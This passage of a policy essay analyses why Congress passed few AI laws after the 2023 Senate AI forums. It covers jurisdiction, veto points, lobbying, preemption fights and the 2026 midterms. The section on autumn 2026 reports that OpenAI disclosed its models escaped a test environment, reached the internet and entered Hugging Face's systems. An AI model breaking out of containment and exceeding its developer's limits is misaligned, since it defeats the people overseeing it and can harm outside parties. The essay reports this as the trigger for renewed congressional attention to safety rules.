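Young's comments support Schumer's account and are probably better evidence, since he had no reason to embarrass his own party. He told Axios that nobody had given him a substantive objection to the Future of AI Innovation Act, and he offered to "call it something else".

But Schumer's explanation doesn't account for the bills that were in trouble before the election. Fischer blocked the election bills in July. House leaders were resisting national privacy and children's safety bills, according to Axios (2024). The Commerce Committee, chaired by Democrat Maria Cantwell, postponed its vote on AI bills several times. DLA Piper (2024) noted that the committee had pulled the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act from a meeting in May.

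### Did the camps' disagreements stop the bills?

The camps' strong disagreement at the forums was probably not the main reason few laws followed, because Congress also did not pass measures that nearly everyone supported. Everyone at the second forum supported significant federal funding, but Congress never provided the emergency money that the roadmap requested. Seven members of the Commerce Committee voted against the CREATE AI Act, and even the election officials' bill, which had unanimous support in committee, failed to become law.

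Cruz's amendment on disparate impact is better evidence for this explanation. He also mocked the idea that AI companies needed to be "saved from themselves", and said existential dangers were all theoretical. He therefore rejected both the present-harms and catastrophic-risk frames in favour of innovation, and his main argument was competition with China. Cruz was a bigger obstacle to civil-rights groups and people worried about extinction than they were to each other, though they spent a lot of energy disputing which of them distracted from the other.

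The fate of the bills also counts against the claim that talk of extinction crowded out present harms, at least in the Senate's last months of work on AI in 2024. Romney introduced his bill after the package had failed, so it took almost none of the Senate's time. Schumer and Johnson put off the issues of bias and jobs to concentrate on research bills, although one of these would also have supported the Safety Institute.

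### Five months, then an election

The hosts spent from December 6 to May 15 writing a document that mostly asked other people to write bills. Rounds had said after the last forum that they were considering "five or six" bills, but he wouldn't name them. He told Axios that committees would be less willing to accept bills if the four hosts claimed ownership in advance. He was probably right about committee chairs, but this approach used up time.

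By the time the Commerce Committee voted, Congress was about to leave for its August break in an election year. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) already described the bills as unlikely to pass. If the roadmap had come out in January, the committee might have finished by spring, and the research bills might have passed before the election gave Republicans a reason to wait.

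The delay does less to explain why the other bills did not pass. Klobuchar's were ready in May and failed because Fischer disagreed with them. The actors' bill has had three years to pass. If lack of time had been the main problem, the next Congress should have done much better, since it began in January 2025 with two full years ahead of it.

Divided committee jurisdiction better explains why nobody produced a broad law than why the narrower bills failed. A law covering hiring, lending, health care and dangerous models together would have required several chairs to give up some control. Most of the bills in the table were narrow enough for one committee, and most of them got through that committee before failing.

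### Too many places to stop a bill

The Senate's 60-vote threshold, in theory its biggest obstacle, affected these bills only indirectly, since none of them failed in a vote to end debate. Forcing a vote on a bill can take days, so leaders do it for only a few bills and try to pass the rest by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Schumer controlled the schedule and could have forced votes on Klobuchar's bills, but he didn't, and Democrats could not have won those votes alone.

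The House blocked several bills that had overwhelming support in the Senate. According to the privacy association IAPP, the children's online safety bill passed the Senate 91–3 in 2024 but failed in the House. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of AI-generated sexual images sue, passed the Senate unanimously that July, as Schumer told his colleagues the next week. It didn't pass the House that year either.

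But House Republican leaders weren't holding up the research bills. Speaker Johnson was negotiating over them, and Schumer praised those talks in the same speech in which he blamed Senate Republicans.

Different people stopped different bills. Fischer blocked the election bills, Cruz and a few colleagues held up the research bills, House leaders resisted the privacy and children's safety bills, and a dispute about government funding stopped the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2024. An AI bill had to get past all of them in a few months. This explanation fits more of the bills than any other. It also accounts for the success of the defence provisions, because Congress was going to pass a defence act with or without them.

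### Lobbying

Even bills that companies supported failed, though companies had an interest in avoiding new duties. OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce backed Klobuchar's ban on election deepfakes. BSA, the software trade group, urged Congress to require impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI, according to Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024). The committee approved a bill requiring risk assessments for some critical uses, but it also failed.

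An endorsement is easy for a company to give, however, and it doesn't show how its lobbyists spent their time. Lobbying may also have had more influence on which bills senators were willing to write than on whether those bills passed. Nobody in the working group introduced a bill to license powerful models, require employers to bargain over AI or make lenders test for discrimination. The companies' private meetings with senators could be part of the reason, but that can't be determined from what happened to the bills senators did introduce.

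### Biden's executive order

In October 2023, while the forums were under way, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Congress may have felt less need to act because the executive branch already had. If so, the pressure on Congress should have increased when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but Congress passed no law to replace it.

The order probably also made legislation harder by turning the Safety Institute into a partisan issue. Cruz said the Future of AI Innovation Act would write Biden's instructions into law and called the institute "radical", according to MeriTalk. Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024) reported that the committee rejected his amendment to rescind the order 14–12 along party lines. Axios wrote that no other senator supported Cruz's proposal to replace the bill with a ten-year moratorium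 on the order and anything similar. These may have been two versions of the amendment. If the party-line count is right, even Republicans who accepted the bill were willing to vote against Biden's order.

### Secrecy

Hickok and Rotenberg, who had objected to closed meetings from the start, argued in November 2026 that the secrecy contributed to the failure. They wrote that without public hearings, neither journalists nor the public understood the proposals or why Congress needed to act.

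A lack of public hearings does not easily explain why few laws followed, because bills that had them also stalled. Klobuchar's committee held a hearing on AI and elections where witnesses from both parties called the threat real, but Fischer still objected. The privacy bill had a hearing in July 2024 and got no further in the Senate.

Hickok and Rotenberg also show that public concern has grown. The Pew Research Center found that 37 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, and 52 percent were in June 2026. But the figure had already reached 52 percent in August 2023, a month before the first forum, so the senators had a worried public throughout.

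The argument works better as a narrower claim, that a public record would have given Klobuchar something stronger to cite for her bills. When she asked the Senate to pass them, she said the forum on elections had reached a consensus that federal legislation was necessary. Huddleston had urged Congress in her written statement to check existing law first, which makes that consensus doubtful. Without a transcript, nobody could establish what the other guests had agreed to, and a senator who opposed the bills could ignore the claim. Fischer didn't mention it, and a public record might not have changed her vote.

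### The fight over state laws

From 2025, Congress argued more about whether to stop states from regulating AI companies than about whether to regulate the companies itself. House Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Supporters tried again with that year's defence bill but failed despite Trump's backing, MeriTalk reported. Trump then directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court.

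The 99–1 vote was a serious defeat for the technology companies that wanted a single national standard. It also showed that the obstacles in Congress could protect regulation as well as prevent it. The states kept their power to legislate, and a technology trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who helped lead the House's work on AI, wanted Congress to write federal rules and then override conflicting state laws (known as preemption). Otherwise, he told an audience in March 2025, "the states are going to be out in front of us," according to Tech Brew's *Policymakers weigh in on the future of US AI regulation*. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would block some state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)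 reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would cover only developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model, and it would stop states from adding their own requirements for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill would also give legal standing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Trump administration's new name for the Safety Institute.

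Rounds took a slower approach. In March 2026 he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a commission on AI and the economy, made up of lawmakers and outside experts, that would deliver its final recommendations 13 months after the bill became law, according to FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*. Anton Korinek had asked for something similar at the workforce forum. A commission could produce better evidence about jobs, but it would also mean further consultation with experts, more than two years after Rounds hosted nine meetings with them.

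### The alarm of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Congress suddenly began paying much more attention to catastrophic AI risks. OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment, connected to the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, whose head had attended the first forum. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry on September 8 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Musk agreed within hours, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

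In 2023, the sceptics Andrew Ng and Martin Casado could describe loss of control as speculation. These events answered that complaint with an actual case of models acting outside the limits their developer had set. They fell far short of human extinction, but they made the request for compulsory testing and incident reporting much easier to defend.

Congress did not pass anything quickly. The House had four working days left before members went home to campaign. Johnson warned that emergency regulation would make the country "lose the race to China", while another Republican, Anna Paulina Luna, wanted a special session on AI. Bernie Sanders, an independent allied with the Democrats, wanted to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems, but some Democrats preferred safety reviews or compulsory reporting. A bipartisan bill would have required developers to keep the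 ability to shut down their most powerful systems, a requirement Bengio and Russell had wanted in 2023.

Schumer asked for a classified briefing for all senators. That may have been necessary for intelligence about China and cyberattacks, but his first AI effort had also begun with one. In October Warner and two other Democrats introduced a bill on AI risk management and security, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

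### After the midterms

On November 3, 2026, voters gave the Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll that Hickok and Rotenberg cite, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the question combined AI with data centres, which faced intense local opposition, the result isn't a clear mandate for rules on AI models.

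The Democrats immediately returned to the problem of committees. Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján had each asked for a select committee on AI in September. Luján wrote that the subject "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). The four hosts had said almost the same thing in 2024. Luján's committee would hold hearings and recommend policy, leaving the existing committees in place.

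John Hickenlooper of Colorado made the same request to both candidates for Democratic leader. He told the Associated Press, "There’s a perception that we haven’t done anything." Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer, supported a joint committee. Ron Wyden, who was about to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. To protect their jurisdictions, some incoming House chairs were lobbying against a similar panel. A select committee could build expertise and hold the public hearings that the forums lacked, but it would not have saved most of the 2024 bills, which failed after leaving committee.

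Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on December 1 by 38 votes to 12, according to WPXI's *The Latest*. He had not said whether he supported a select committee. His spokeswoman promised "comprehensive legislation" on risks to national security, workers and consumers, although he had rejected one big package in 2024. A package would let him trade one camp's request for another's, but it would also give more senators and committee chairs reasons to object.

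With 56 seats, Schumer will need four Republicans to end debate, down from nine in 2024. Vanguard's *US Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader despite leftist challenge* (2026) noted that Van Hollen had wanted to change the rules that let 41 senators block most bills. Even without those rules, Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. After Schumer's victory, Trump mentioned the veto but also said "we want to make deals too", though not specifically about AI.

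State laws may be the hardest part of any deal. After the election, Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would survive. She also added audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. He still hoped to pass the summer version before the new Congress met on January 3, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). On December 1, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" in criticising the summer version's three-year block on state rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

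Cruz may have changed his position the most. Two years after dismissing existential dangers as theoretical, he told the Associated Press that he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", though he said a new committee "makes no sense". If he means it, Schumer could have one of his four Republicans for a law on testing the most powerful models. Cruz did not extend the offer to biased lending or hiring software, and his 2024 amendment would have barred agencies from even recommending the tests that civil-rights groups wanted.
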